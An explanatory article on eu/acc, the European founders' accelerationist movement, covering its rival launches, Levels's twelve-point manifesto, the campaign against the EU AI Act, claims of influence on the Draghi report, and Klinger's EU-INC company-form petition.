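# eu/acc: the European accelerationist movement among tech founders

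## Spring 2024: two groups of founders launch eu/acc

European accelerationism, or eu/acc, is a slogan and loose movement that European technology founders adopted on the social network X in spring 2024. They want to make it quicker and cheaper to start a company in Europe and to sell across the continent, and most of them blame the law for the delay. The name adapts e/acc, or effective accelerationism, an American online movement from 2022 whose followers want engineers to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. Several people have run projects under the eu/acc name, and more than one of them has a claim to have started the movement. Their demands overlap, but they disagree considerably about what is wrong with Europe.

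### e/acc and its arrival in Europe

In May 2022 a pseudonymous user, "Beff Jezos", announced effective accelerationism on Twitter, now X. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* is a fairly sympathetic account of what followed. Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", and many readers could not tell what the movement was for, though it was clearer what it opposed. The name is a mocking reference to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Verdon's followers call people who want to slow down "decels", short for decelerationists. Verdon also wrote that "degrowth is death", referring to the view that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less. He and a fellow founder insisted that they had nothing against work on aligning AI with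 human welfare, but they objected to fear as a guide.

Verdon also wanted civilisation to climb the "Kardashev gradient", according to Wikipedia's article *Effective accelerationism*. The phrase refers to a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they can harness, and the hope was to spread consciousness through the universe. In some early e/acc writing, that consciousness did not have to remain human, because machines might succeed us.

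Most European founders seem to have discovered e/acc through the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a 5,000-word manifesto for "techno-optimism" in October 2023. Two months later, in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, Smith (2023) found European founders adding "e/acc" to their profiles. Smith credits Andreessen with inspiring the subculture, but Verdon's post came about 17 months before the manifesto. Peadar Coyle, who co-founded a London audio startup, liked e/acc as an answer to talk of AI taking over the world. Arturo de Pablo, who was building an AI company in Madrid, called the EU's planned AI law "complete nonsense" and thought engineers should build first and work out the controls later.

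Erik Kannike, chief strategy officer of the Estonian defence startup SensusQ, whom Smith also interviewed, was already trying to coin "eu/acc" in December 2023, but meant something much milder by it. He thought the EU's slower, more thorough regulation was a strength, credited the AI law with making clear how companies must behave, and called the extra work that privacy law imposes on startups "a good thing". The later eu/acc founders used the same label, in one case for nearly the opposite position.

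### How the EU makes law

Nearly everything these founders wanted from Europe depends on one legislative procedure. As a rule, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The proposal goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. Both can amend it, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same text. On most subjects, the Council needs the support of at least 15 countries representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On tax, it needs all 27, and Parliament only gives an opinion.

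The result may be a regulation, which applies directly in every country, or a directive, which sets aims that each country writes into its own law. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, Parliament approved it in March 2024, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May 2024, a few weeks after the founders' first posts.

Voters do not choose commissioners. National leaders propose a Commission president, whom Parliament elects. Governments nominate the other members, and Parliament then accepts or rejects them as a team.

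### The two launches

On 29 April 2024 Pieter Levels, a Dutch internet entrepreneur living in Portugal, posted on X that it was time for a European version of e/acc. He introduced the name eu/acc and the slogan "Innovate, don't regulate", and attacked a "degrowth anti-tech anti-capitalist mind virus" that he thought had infected most Europeans. In February 2025, writing as levelsio in *eu/acc AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the product-launch site Product Hunt, he gave the personal background. Business students had laughed at his plan to be an entrepreneur, and acquaintances in Amsterdam had asked when he would get a real job while his website was earning thousands a month.

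For months the project consisted mostly of posts and clothing. In September 2024, Flanders noted in *What's New*, a newsletter for independent founders, that Levels had been selling "Make Europe Great Again" hats and eu/acc hoodies. A website, euacc.com, followed in December, and the X account @euaccofficial carries the same slogans. The site's main text, the *Manifesto*, names Levels as the founder and gives 29 April as the founding date. It also displays approval from two figures in the original American movement. Verdon reposted the label in June 2024, and Andreessen answered another post in December with a heart-eyed emoji.

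The second launch came a day after the first. On 30 April Andreas Klinger, an investor who had spent five years in San Francisco and backed more than a hundred companies, published a long essay, *Dear Europe, please wake up* (Klinger, 2024). It ends with "eu/acc - let's go" and does not mention Levels. The label appears only in the title and the last line, so Klinger may have added it to an essay he was already writing when Levels posted. He may equally have come up with the name independently, as Kannike had.

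Six weeks later, Wanat (2024) reported in *Eu/acc wants to show European tech isn’t just a meme*, an article for the European startup news site Sifted, that Klinger and "a group of other founders" had launched an eu/acc manifesto in May. The manifesto promised progress through "innovation, technology, and a Europe-positive mindset". Klinger had gathered 2,000 people on the chat platform Discord and was in informal talks with the Commission. He had also written to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister then preparing a report on European competitiveness, but had not yet received a reply. Wanat does not mention Levels or name the other founders.

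A later source, European Angel Summit's speaker biography *Benoit Vandevivere*, names Vandevivere as the founder of @euacchq, another eu/acc account on X. He is an engineer and lawyer who has held senior posts at several technology companies. The people behind the account also ran a Bluesky feed named eu/acc and a site at eu-acc.com, an address that differs from Levels's only by a hyphen. In its posts from February to August 2025, the group attacked the "notary cartel" in company law, called for a single European capital market, surveyed investors and followed the Commission's consultation on a European company form. Vandevivere spoke for eu/acc at a London conference in that period. Neither the biography nor the feed mentions Levels or Klinger. Vandevivere may have been among Klinger's unnamed co-founders of May 2024, but no public link between them has surfaced.

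Accounts of who founded and led eu/acc differ, and a better source probably wouldn't settle the question. Kannike is the first person known to have used the label, Levels wrote the post that his own site treats as the founding, and Klinger had a community and a reporter's attention by June. Klinger seems to have cared least about the credit. WeAreDevelopers' *Andreas Klinger*, a later biography, lists EU-INC, the petition for a European company form that he went on to co-lead, but leaves out eu/acc. Levels's site directs readers to that petition, so the two camps were not rivals on this point. When Klinger took questions about EU-INC on Product Hunt in February 2025, one commenter asked whether it duplicated "Pieter's initiative".

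### The twelve points

Only Levels's branch published a long programme, which began as a shorter list. His Telegram channel, also named eu/acc, includes six recommendations that he sent to Draghi and made public in September 2024, all about startups, their taxes or AI. A second list of six, in December, added teaching AI in schools. The manifesto on euacc.com has twelve points. Readers can submit ideas and vote on them, and Levels presents the result as the work of "tens of thousands of people", though on Product Hunt he had mentioned thousands of people with tens of thousands of ideas. He does not explain how the votes led to the twelve points.

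| Kind | Demand, with its number on the list | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Exempt companies with revenue under €10 million from complex EU rules (1); repeal the cookie-consent law (3); embrace AI and avoid "premature regulation" (8) | Less EU law |
| Company law | One EU-wide company form that founders can set up online (4); bankruptcy rules that favour restructuring and shield founders' personal assets (10) | New EU law for 4; national reform or new EU law for 10 |
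| Tax | No corporate tax for a company's first three years (6); tax stock options at sale, not at exercise (7) | 27 national decisions, or one unanimous EU decision |
| Migration | Let skilled workers and their families live and work in any European country; make unskilled immigration harder (2) | A more common migration policy |
| Language | Make English the EU's primary language, and the second official language of every member state (11) | Much deeper integration |
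| Education | Teach technology, coding and AI in all schools and universities (12) | National policy |
| Energy | Build a European energy strategy around nuclear power (5) | Mostly national policy |
| Speech | Champion free speech and end censorship (9) | Unclear; probably less EU law |

Levels's site describes eu/acc as "a movement to deregulate and save Europe", but fewer than half of the demands in the table are for deregulation. Points 1, 3 and 8 would clearly remove or prevent EU rules. The free speech point would too if it is aimed at the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which Levels has accused of stifling speech, but the point doesn't name a law. The demands on the company form, the English language and the free movement of skilled migrants would all require the EU to do more than it does now. The tax demands are awkward for a campaign aimed at Brussels, because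 national governments set corporate tax rates and guard that power closely.

Some items on the list have little to do with startups. Nuclear power matters to every household, and stricter rules on unskilled migrants have no obvious benefit for founders. These additions lost Levels support among people who otherwise wished the project well. In the levelsio thread, one commenter objected to the migration, speech and language points, arguing that Europe should offer chances to people fleeing poverty or war, that spreading disinformation is not free speech, and that countries have reason to protect their own languages. Another said that most Europeans want the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and that a single capital market would appeal to plumbers as well as programmers.

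The document is surprisingly practical compared with its American model. Levels kept the optimism, the memes and the hostility to degrowth. He dropped the Kardashev gradient and the idea of machines succeeding humans, and reduced the quarrel with AI safety to a complaint about early regulation. He also added a list of requests to governments. European founders wanted a public authority to build something for them, whereas Verdon had mostly wanted cautious people out of the way.

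### Fragmentation or regulation

Klinger's essay makes two demands: a single European company form, and English from the first years of school. The twelve demands in Levels's manifesto cover both subjects, and this overlap is the best evidence that the two men belonged to one movement. They differ more in how they explain Europe's problems.

Klinger spends the first half of the essay defending Europeans against what he calls American propaganda. He argues that they work long enough hours and aren't afraid of risk, since a fifth of the founders of American "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars) are European. The problem, he says, is "friction" rather than taxes, and it comes from every country having different regulations, not from any single regulation.

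Klinger argues that differences in company law discourage early investment. Suppose an investor wants to put $30,000 into a young company abroad. In the United States, the company is almost certainly a Delaware Inc, meaning it is incorporated under Delaware law, and the investor signs a standard contract with one click. In Europe, the investor may have to spend another $10,000 to $15,000 on lawyers to understand an unfamiliar legal form, and many will not bother. Klinger tells of one company that lost a leading education investor, who withdrew on learning that it was a GmbH, the German-style limited company, because the deal could not close in the two weeks before Christmas. He argues that small delays compound, so if every day is 1% harder for one competitor and the market has room for only one or two winners, that competitor ends up with very little.

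The evidence here is one investor's experience, and Klinger knows that an investor's call for easier investing can look self-serving. He answers that professional investors profit from the mess because it keeps foreign competitors away and valuations low, so founders have more to gain from a common form. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with his own stories, in which investors are the ones who give up. In the interview with Wanat, he advised founders to become a Delaware Inc if they could get it past their local tax authorities, though he conceded that this was bad for European countries in the long run.

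Levels sees the amount of law as the problem. He argues that complying with a rule costs a one-person business nearly as much as a large one, which also has a legal department. His example in the levelsio thread is Meta, which can train giant AI models and survive the legal risk, while a small startup that broke the same law would go under. His point about fixed costs is good, and it supports exempting small firms. It gives much less support to his other demand in the thread, the immediate repeal of the GDPR, the AI Act and three more laws for everyone, including Meta.

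He also holds that EU regulation "directly caused" Europe's shortage of large technology companies, but the dates make this doubtful. The GDPR took effect in 2018, and the EU adopted its two big platform laws in 2022. Klinger dates the defeat to the rise of Google and Facebook, well before all three laws. The more modest claim that these laws are holding back newer companies could still be true.

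The two diagnoses can also conflict. Before the GDPR, each country had its own data-protection law. If the EU repealed the GDPR, governments would almost certainly write their own laws again, and a founder selling across the EU would face 27 of them. VATMOSS, which Levels lists first among the laws he blames, was a scheme that let a seller of digital services file one VAT return instead of registering in every customer's country. Presumably he objects to the underlying duty to charge each customer's national rate, but those rates differ because national governments set them, which is the problem Klinger complains about.

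Although Levels favors deregulation, he wrote in the levelsio thread that he was "very in favor of a federal union of Europe" and would replace the Commission with an elected body. Klinger wants common standards without "complete control by Brussels", and thinks talk of grand unification scares people off.

They also disagree about who holds power. Levels thinks the Commission is "not democratically elected and creates the laws in the EU". The first claim is roughly fair, since voters have only an indirect say over commissioners, but the second is wrong. The Commission writes the first draft, which is a real power, and can fill in technical detail afterwards where a law allows. However, elected members of Parliament and ministers from elected governments adopted the GDPR, both platform laws and the AI Act. Klinger, in *LET'S FIX EUROPE FOR STARTUPS*, told a questioner that the leaders of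 the member states "ultimately hold all the power in Brussels". This leaves out Parliament, but it is the better guide for anyone trying to get a law passed.

Levels's repeal list includes the ePrivacy Regulation, which can't be repealed because it never became law. Its failure shows the limits of the Commission's power. The Commission proposed it in 2017, but national governments took four years to agree on a position, and their talks with Parliament produced no agreement. In February 2025, the month of the Product Hunt thread, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Cookie banners come from an older directive, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2002 and tightened in 2009.

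## 2024 to 2026: the campaign against the AI Act and the claim of influence

The AI Act was the newest law on Levels's repeal list. Most of its obligations had not taken effect when he started attacking it, and the heaviest still have not. There is little evidence yet of the law's effects, so the argument has mostly been about what it will do to startups.

### What the Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, such as software that infers employees' emotions from their faces, and adds no requirements for most others, including spam filters and video games. Makers of chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine. The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place.

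Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must also notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

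The AI Act can apply to a company of any size, Accountancy Europe (2025), a federation of accountants' associations, warned in a guide for advisers to small firms. Small firms can, however, file simpler documentation, pay lower fees for assessments and run a quality system suited to their size. They also get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in a sandbox is exempt from fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to third parties, according to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

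Article 99 of the Act caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at a fixed sum or a percentage of annual revenue, whichever is lower. The figures are €35 million or 7% for using a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk duties. PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* warned small American businesses of penalties of up to €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher, which is the ceiling for a large company that uses a banned practice.

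### The €10 million exemption

In *My recommendations for mario draghi's EU competitiveness report* (2024), Levels proposed exempting businesses that earn less than €10 million a year from the AI Act, the GDPR, VATMOSS and some labour laws. He argued that they would have the resources to comply once they passed that threshold. He also thought that the EU had regulated AI before Europe had contributed much to it, and called this "a case of sour grapes". By February 2025 he wanted the Act repealed.

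The threshold is the same as the EU's turnover limit for a "small" company. About 99% of European companies are small or smaller, so the exemption would leave the law applying to very few firms.

The campaign against the Act was largely Levels's work. In his 2024 interview with Sifted, Klinger complained that young Europeans think they must move to America to start a good AI company, but he blamed Europe's 27 legal systems and did not mention the AI Act. The eu-acc.com group's posts in 2025 dealt mainly with company law and capital markets.

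Two invented companies show what the exemption would do. Suppose that a firm with 25 employees and €3 million in revenue sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruitment is on the high-risk list. Before selling the product, the firm must:

- identify the risks and check its data for bias;
- write technical documentation, and instructions for the employers who buy the software;
- build in record-keeping, and a way for a person to overrule the ranking;
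- test the software's accuracy and security;
- set up a quality-management system, assess its own compliance and enter the product in an EU database.

After the sale, it must monitor the software and report serious incidents. It does not need an outside auditor, but this is still a lot of work for 25 people.

The maximum fine is much less frightening. It is the lower of €15 million and 3% of €3 million, so the ceiling is €90,000. If the firm added a feature that read candidates' emotions from interview videos, which the Act bans, the ceiling would be 7%, or €210,000. Levels's argument that Meta can survive breaking the law while a startup "would get crushed" is therefore weak on fines, since Meta's ceiling for the same breach would be billions of euros. His argument is stronger on the cost of compliance.

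The exemption would remove every duty on that list, and the fine. An unfair ranking harms a rejected applicant just as much when the vendor is small, and one small vendor can screen applicants for hundreds of employers. Since Levels would also exempt the firm from the GDPR, applicants would lose their right to see what data it holds on them. Employers with more than €10 million in revenue would still have duties, such as having a person oversee the software, but they would have to carry them out without any right to documentation from the vendor.

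A laboratory with a hundred employees, €1 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model well above the 10^25 threshold and release it in Europe for free. Under the Act, it would have all the systemic-risk duties. The small-firm rule does not cover fines on providers of general-purpose models, so the maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this laboratory, that is €15 million. Under Levels's exemption, it would have no duties until it had made €10 million in sales.

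Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory, is one such company. It raised $1 billion in 2024, three months after its founding and without a product. Draghi estimated in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) that training a single next-generation system could soon cost that much. A company that can pay for such training can also pay for lawyers, so revenue is a poor measure of whether a company can afford to comply, which is how Levels wants to use it, and a worse measure of what a product can do. The Act's rule on fines has a milder version of the same flaw. Read literally, it caps fines at zero for a startup that gives away a high-risk system and earns nothing, although regulators could still order the system off the market.

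Levels could handle the second case by adding a limit on funding or computing power. The CV firm is harder for him because its ordinary product poses the risk that the law addresses. The Digital Services Act gives him a precedent by exempting small platforms from many of its duties. But a platform with few users can usually do less harm, which isn't true of recruitment software from a vendor with few employees. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, lobbied instead for lower compliance costs for small firms together with strict rules for the large models that many of them build on.

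### Repeal or relief

A commenter named Ben Griese put a similar idea to Levels in the levelsio thread. Griese asked why breaking the law was a good example, and argued that deregulation would only make it easier for giant corporations to get away with it. He suggested loosening rules for small companies and tightening them as companies grow. He also warned that "deregulation" might be the wrong word for anyone who wanted traction in the EU. Levels answered, "Yep I agree with this," and added that the main problem was the amount of work.

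That answer is hard to reconcile with his call for repeal, and the position he accepted from Griese is easier to defend. He also exaggerated the work involved when he complained of having to register "for every single thing you do related to AI", because the Act's duty to register applies mainly to high-risk systems.

He had exaggerated more in September 2024, when he wrote on the eu/acc Telegram channel that the Act had "made it impossible to build an AI startup in Europe". The law had been in force for about six weeks, and its first bans would not take effect for more than four months. Investors had just valued Mistral, a Paris AI company founded the year before, at almost €6 billion.

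Fear of future rules can still keep companies away, and opponents of the Act outside eu/acc have offered examples. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur whose software adapts lessons to each child. He would not enter Europe because he thought his product would soon be illegal there. The Act allows high-risk software if the maker meets its requirements, so he seems to have misread it, but a law also does harm when an interested founder misreads it this badly and stays away.

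*Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), by the American think tank ITIF, cites Scale AI, which chose London over the EU, and Meta, which withheld a new model from European users. Meta objected mainly to data-protection law at the time, so its decision is weaker evidence against the AI Act. Five months before Levels asked for repeal on Product Hunt, ITIF already wanted the EU to rescind the Act and start again.

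Other critics blame poor coordination between the AI Act and other European laws, which leaves small firms meeting several sets of duties at once. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with people from business, universities and civil society, who thought this was the main obstacle. The sample is small, but Draghi had come to a similar view. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column for privacy professionals, he wanted to remove the overlaps between the Act and the GDPR. Clearer and better-matched rules would help the CV firm considerably without weakening protection for the people whose CVs it reads.

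### What Levels can claim from the Draghi report

Levels's largest claim is that he has already changed EU policy. On 9 September 2024, the day Draghi's report came out, he wrote that Draghi had asked for his recommendations a few weeks earlier, that they had spoken on a call, and that the text he then wrote "is included in the report". The Telegram version has six points, and the version on his blog adds a seventh, on teaching. The claim spread quickly. Flanders wrote in *Pieter Levels influences report on European competitiveness* that several of the suggestions "made the final report", including the three years without corporate tax.

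The table compares the seven points with Draghi's main strategy and with the innovation chapter of *The future of European competitiveness*, where proposals for startups would appear.

| Levels's request | Draghi's nearest proposal | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt firms with revenue under €10 million | Study how rules affect small companies, aiming to spare them those that only large ones can meet | Similar aim, but no threshold and no list of laws |
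| One EU-wide company form | An "Innovative European Company", for startups that qualify by research spending, patents or staff | Close, but narrower |
| Online registration on one EU site | Central registration and a single digital identity | Close |
| No corporate tax for three years | Harmonise "a few key aspects" of tax for the new company form | None |
| Tax stock options at sale | Delay tax on capital gains that investors put back into startups | A different tax |
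| Stop treating AI as an enemy | More computing power, shared data and coordinated sandboxes | Similar mood, far more detail |
| Teach technology and AI in all schools | Revise curricula and train more people in digital skills | Loose |

Three of the requests have a recognisable counterpart in Draghi's proposals, and two more overlap with them in a general way. The proposals don't contain the tax holiday that Flanders reported. They don't use Levels's wording either, so "included" can at most mean that Draghi's team took his text as one submission among many.

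Even the close matches do not show that Draghi took the ideas from Levels. The Commission had asked for the report in September 2023, and a call a few weeks before publication came very late for a document of about 400 pages. LobbyControl's open letter *Draghi report lacks transparency and risks capture by big business* (2024) notes that Draghi previewed some of the contents in a speech on 16 April 2024. That was 13 days before Levels launched eu/acc. Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, proposed an optional European company code the same month.

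Draghi's criticism of the AI Act also differs from Levels's. He objected that the extra duties for general-purpose models depend on a computing threshold that some leading models already exceed. This concerns AI laboratories more than one-person businesses. He agreed with Levels that heavy regulation favours large companies, but he also wanted to double the EU's research budget to €200 billion, and eu/acc's manifesto contains no similar proposal.

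The Commission later published a list of 236 contributors to the report. Soler (2024), in *Critics slam Mario Draghi's landmark EU competitiveness report as 'one-sided'*, names Google, Amazon, the European Central Bank and several universities among them. She does not mention Levels, but she names only a handful of the 236. Being on the list would not prove much, because the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of green groups, was on it and told Soler that it had asked to meet Draghi's team and had taken no part in the process.

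The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted the entries. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Between the lines* (2024) attributes 157 of them, about two-thirds, to companies, business associations and consultancies, and only 12 to NGOs, trade unions, and consumer and patient groups. Thirteen organisations had written to Draghi about this in May, according to The Good Lobby's *Open letter to Mario Draghi and Ursula von der Leyen* (2024). The watchdogs complained that he never answered, and concluded that large parts of his report "read like a corporate wishlist".

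The number of corporate submissions is relevant to Levels's story, though it does not make any recommendation wrong. In December 2024 he wrote on the eu/acc channel that rich families with big companies have access to government in Europe and "Startups don't". If his account of the call is right, he had more access to Draghi than the thirteen organisations did. If two-thirds of the submissions came from business, many probably asked for lighter rules too, which makes his own contribution very hard to identify.

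Levels has read other events the same way. When Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had championed the AI Act, resigned in September 2024, Levels took it as a sign that the attention on X was working. Breton wrote in his resignation letter that he was leaving because Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, had asked France to nominate someone else.

The eu/acc website also lists the Competitiveness Compass, the European Commission's five-year economic roadmap of January 2025, among the movement's achievements. *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*, published by the Commission, says the Compass builds on Draghi's analysis. That connection is well supported, but the movement's claim also depends on Levels having influenced Draghi, which is not well supported.

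### From the pause letters to the digital omnibus

In April 2025 the Commission began talking about making the AI Act easier to comply with. The eu/acc site described its demand on AI as "now being worked on based on eu/acc's recommendations". It offers no evidence, other than the timing, that the Commission was acting on those recommendations.

Much more powerful people soon joined the campaign. In June, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. In July, the heads of 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked von der Leyen to "stop the clock" for two years, as PYMNTS reported. Within days, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Dozens of civil-society organisations, including the digital-rights network EDRi, urged the Commission not to reopen the law because they feared that simplifying it would weaken protections for people assessed by AI systems.

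Draghi himself criticised the AI Act on 16 September, at a conference marking the first anniversary of his report. *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025) quotes him calling it a "source of uncertainty". Bertuzzi (2025) reported that he wanted to pause only the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and to simplify the GDPR radically.

On 19 November the Commission proposed roughly that in its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The package would delay the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. The start would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. The package would also extend some of the relief for small firms to companies in the next size category.

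SMEunited, which represents small businesses, welcomed the delay the next day in a statement that EUbusiness published as *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for large technology companies, pressed for more and sent the legislators eight recommendations under headings such as "robust and ambitious simplification". The centre-right EPP, the largest group in Parliament, listed simplifying the Act among its commitments for the year in *Our Priorities 2026* (2026). In their negotiating positions, Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, to a deadline that depended on the standards. Parliament adopted the final text in June 2026.

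Several forces could have produced this delay without eu/acc. The standards for complying with the law were late, which gave the Commission a practical reason to wait. The French and German governments had called for a postponement in November 2025. The Trump administration had spent the year attacking European technology rules and threatening tariffs over them. Large companies and Draghi had explicitly asked for a pause. Levels's posts may have made it more respectable for founders to say that they disliked the law, and politicians may have noticed, but nobody has measured that effect, and it would be small compared with the others.

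The outcome also looks little like what he asked for. Parliament and the Council neither repealed the Act nor exempted companies by revenue. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), which also argues that the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that Brussels had only gained time. That is about right for the CV firm, which gets 16 more months and then faces nearly all the same work.

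The laboratory gets no extra time. Its duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal, and impose the €15 million fine. The computing threshold that Draghi criticised is still in the law.

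## October 2024 to early 2026: the EU-INC petition

Klinger campaigned on company law rather than the AI Act. His April 2024 essay had already asked for "an EU Inc", and on 14 October that year he and three colleagues launched a petition in Brussels for one, called EU-INC. The lobby group Allied For Startups hosted the launch with Startup Hungary, and its *The European Inc* (2024) credits Klinger with leading it.

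EU-INC's *European Inc. Petition* opens with a scene set in 2035, when a company started in a Krakow garage has become Europe's first to be worth a trillion dollars. To make such a company possible, the signatories asked for standard investment processes, a single stock-option scheme, simpler cross-border hiring and capital flows, and online incorporation in English within 48 hours, but they did not mention the AI Act.

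Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Niklas Zennström of the venture capital firm Atomico and Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands were among the first to sign, according to EU-INC's press release *European tech leaders unite to launch EU Inc* (2024). The law firm Orrick's *EU Inc* (2024) reported that more than 10,000 people had signed within two weeks. The total reached 16,000 by June 2025 and had passed 26,000 by September 2026, when Tech.eu's *100 days to save EU Inc* (2026) appeared. Anyone could sign online, and the organisers invited people from Britain and Switzerland to sign too, so the count is a better measure of goodwill than of how many companies would use the new form.

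*You can just do things* (Klinger, 2025), the fullest account of the campaign, lists a core team of Klinger and five others. Simon Schaefer founded the startup hub Factory and is president of Allied For Startups. Vojtech Horna is head of communications at Index Ventures, a large venture capital firm, and created Not Optional, a campaign for better stock-option rules. Philipp Herkelmann used to run the German arm of the startup investor Entrepreneur First, where Iwona Biernat led legal operations. Luis Cerqueira da Silva manages the many legal entities of Remote.com. Lawyers from Orrick and Bird & Bird volunteered, and more than a hundred other people contributed to a draft that anyone could read and comment on.

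Klinger describes the group as "simply people doing this because it is important", with no association and no donations. The press release calls the campaign "grassroots", which is a bit generous because its leaders included a venture capital firm's communications chief and the president of a lobby group. Investors would also benefit directly from what the campaign requested.

### The link to eu/acc

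EU-INC's *FAQ* lists Klinger as "Co-Initiator eu/acc" and thanks Benoit Vandevivere, the founder of the @euacchq account, as a member of the working group. The press release says the proposal builds on "European Accelerationism" and links to eu-acc.com, the site of Vandevivere's group. These documents publicly link the two men but do not show that they founded eu/acc together. Levels's site also endorses the petition.

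The rest of the campaign came from outside eu/acc. Letta had proposed an optional European business code before eu/acc existed, and Ursula von der Leyen promised something similar in July 2024, three months before the petition. The stock-option plan came largely from Not Optional. The 2,000 people Klinger had gathered on Discord by June 2024 could account for at most a fifth of the first 10,000 signatures. Klinger's long post of June 2025 does not mention eu/acc. EU-INC grew out of one branch of the movement and had the support of the other, but most of its signatories probably never thought of themselves as accelerationists.

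### How an EU-INC would work

Officials in Brussels call an optional set of EU rules a "28th regime", because it would sit beside the 27 national ones and a company could choose it instead. Klinger compares the idea to cloud computing, a general technique that people can use for many products. EU-INC is one such product. The campaign's proposal, summarised in EU-INC's *TL;DR*, has four main parts:

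1. **One legal form.** The same company law covers directors, shares and shareholders' rights in every member state. Founders need no minimum capital.
2. **One registry.** Founders register online at EU level. A programming interface lets banks, law firms and software companies connect their own services, and national registers receive copies.
3. **One investment contract.** The investor pays now and receives shares later. The model is the SAFE, a short standard contract from the American startup accelerator Y Combinator. The drafters avoided a convertible loan, they explain in EU-INC's *EU-FAST*, because some EU countries regulate those heavily.
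4. **One stock-option scheme.** Employees pay tax only when they sell their shares, at their own country's rate for capital gains.

EU-INC's *EU-ESOP* illustrates the last part with a fictional engineer from Amsterdam, Anna, who receives options on 2,000 shares in a Berlin startup. Suppose she can buy the shares at €1 each and does so when they are worth €11. She has gained €20,000 on paper but received no cash. If her country taxed that gain immediately at 40%, she would owe €8,000 on shares that she may not be able to sell and that could become worthless. Under the campaign's scheme, she would owe nothing until a sale.

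Suppose a founder in Vilnius wants €50,000 from an angel investor in Munich, someone who puts their own money into very young companies. Today the founder probably has a UAB, the Lithuanian limited company. The investor must find a Lithuanian lawyer, have the company's papers checked and get advice on local tax. In Tech.eu's *Why Europe's angel investors are rallying behind EU-INC's 28th Regime* (2025), Simon Leicht, a partner at a Berlin venture firm, gives €10,000 as an example of a legal bill for checking a foreign company's documents. That would be 20% of this investment. Klinger, who also uses a Lithuanian example, says he would refuse to invest because he might discover five years later that he had misunderstood the local law.

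With a Delaware Inc, the founder could email a SAFE and have the money within days, probably without the investor calling a lawyer. But the founder would then have to maintain an American company from Vilnius, and Klinger warns that local tax authorities tend to suspect such companies of tax evasion.

With an EU-INC, the founder would register online, send the standard contract and wait for a signature. The investor could look up the company in the European registry. Lithuania would still tax the profits, and Lithuanian law would still protect the staff. The first investors would probably still hire lawyers, since nobody would have used the form before. American investors sign a SAFE quickly because they have seen it hundreds of times, and investors would become that familiar with the EU-INC only after many companies had chosen it.

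The same Tech.eu article includes a counterexample from Estonia, where its reporter has seen angel investors wire €100,000 on the day they met a founder. A small country can evidently make investing fast on its own, at least for investors who already trust its system.

### Three trade-offs

Klinger's June 2025 post is most interesting on what the campaign decided not to ask for.

The team wanted the form open to every company because they could not find a workable definition of a startup. If the test were innovation, a panel of officials would have to decide whether FlixBus, a German coach company worth over a billion euros, is innovative enough. Fast growth is visible only in hindsight, so it can't be the test for who may incorporate. A limit on age, staff or revenue would force a company to change its legal form just as it began to grow quickly, or encourage it to stay small. This is a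 good objection to Draghi's "Innovative European Company", which startups would have to qualify for, and it also applies to Levels's exemption for firms with revenue under €10 million.

The team also rejected what Klinger calls "asterisk" solutions, in which each country adds some European rules to its own company form, so that a GmbH becomes a "GmbH*". Investors would then face 27 new variants in addition to the old forms. He wanted a new registry because he did not want to wait for every country to modernise its own. The EU can pass most single-market laws by qualified majority, but Andersen (2026), a tax and law firm, argues that the treaty article for such laws cannot be used to create an independent EU registration authority. Another article can, but it gives every government a veto.

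The last trade-off, "no goodies", means that an EU-INC would bring no tax breaks and no lighter employment rules. Klinger feared that governments would otherwise imagine their biggest taxpayers posing as "5 startups in a trench coat" and, to protect their revenue, restrict the form to a uselessly small niche. He would put any tax or employment benefits into separate programmes, which a company could join and leave without reincorporating. The think tank Bruegel also left labour law to the member states in its design for a European company form.

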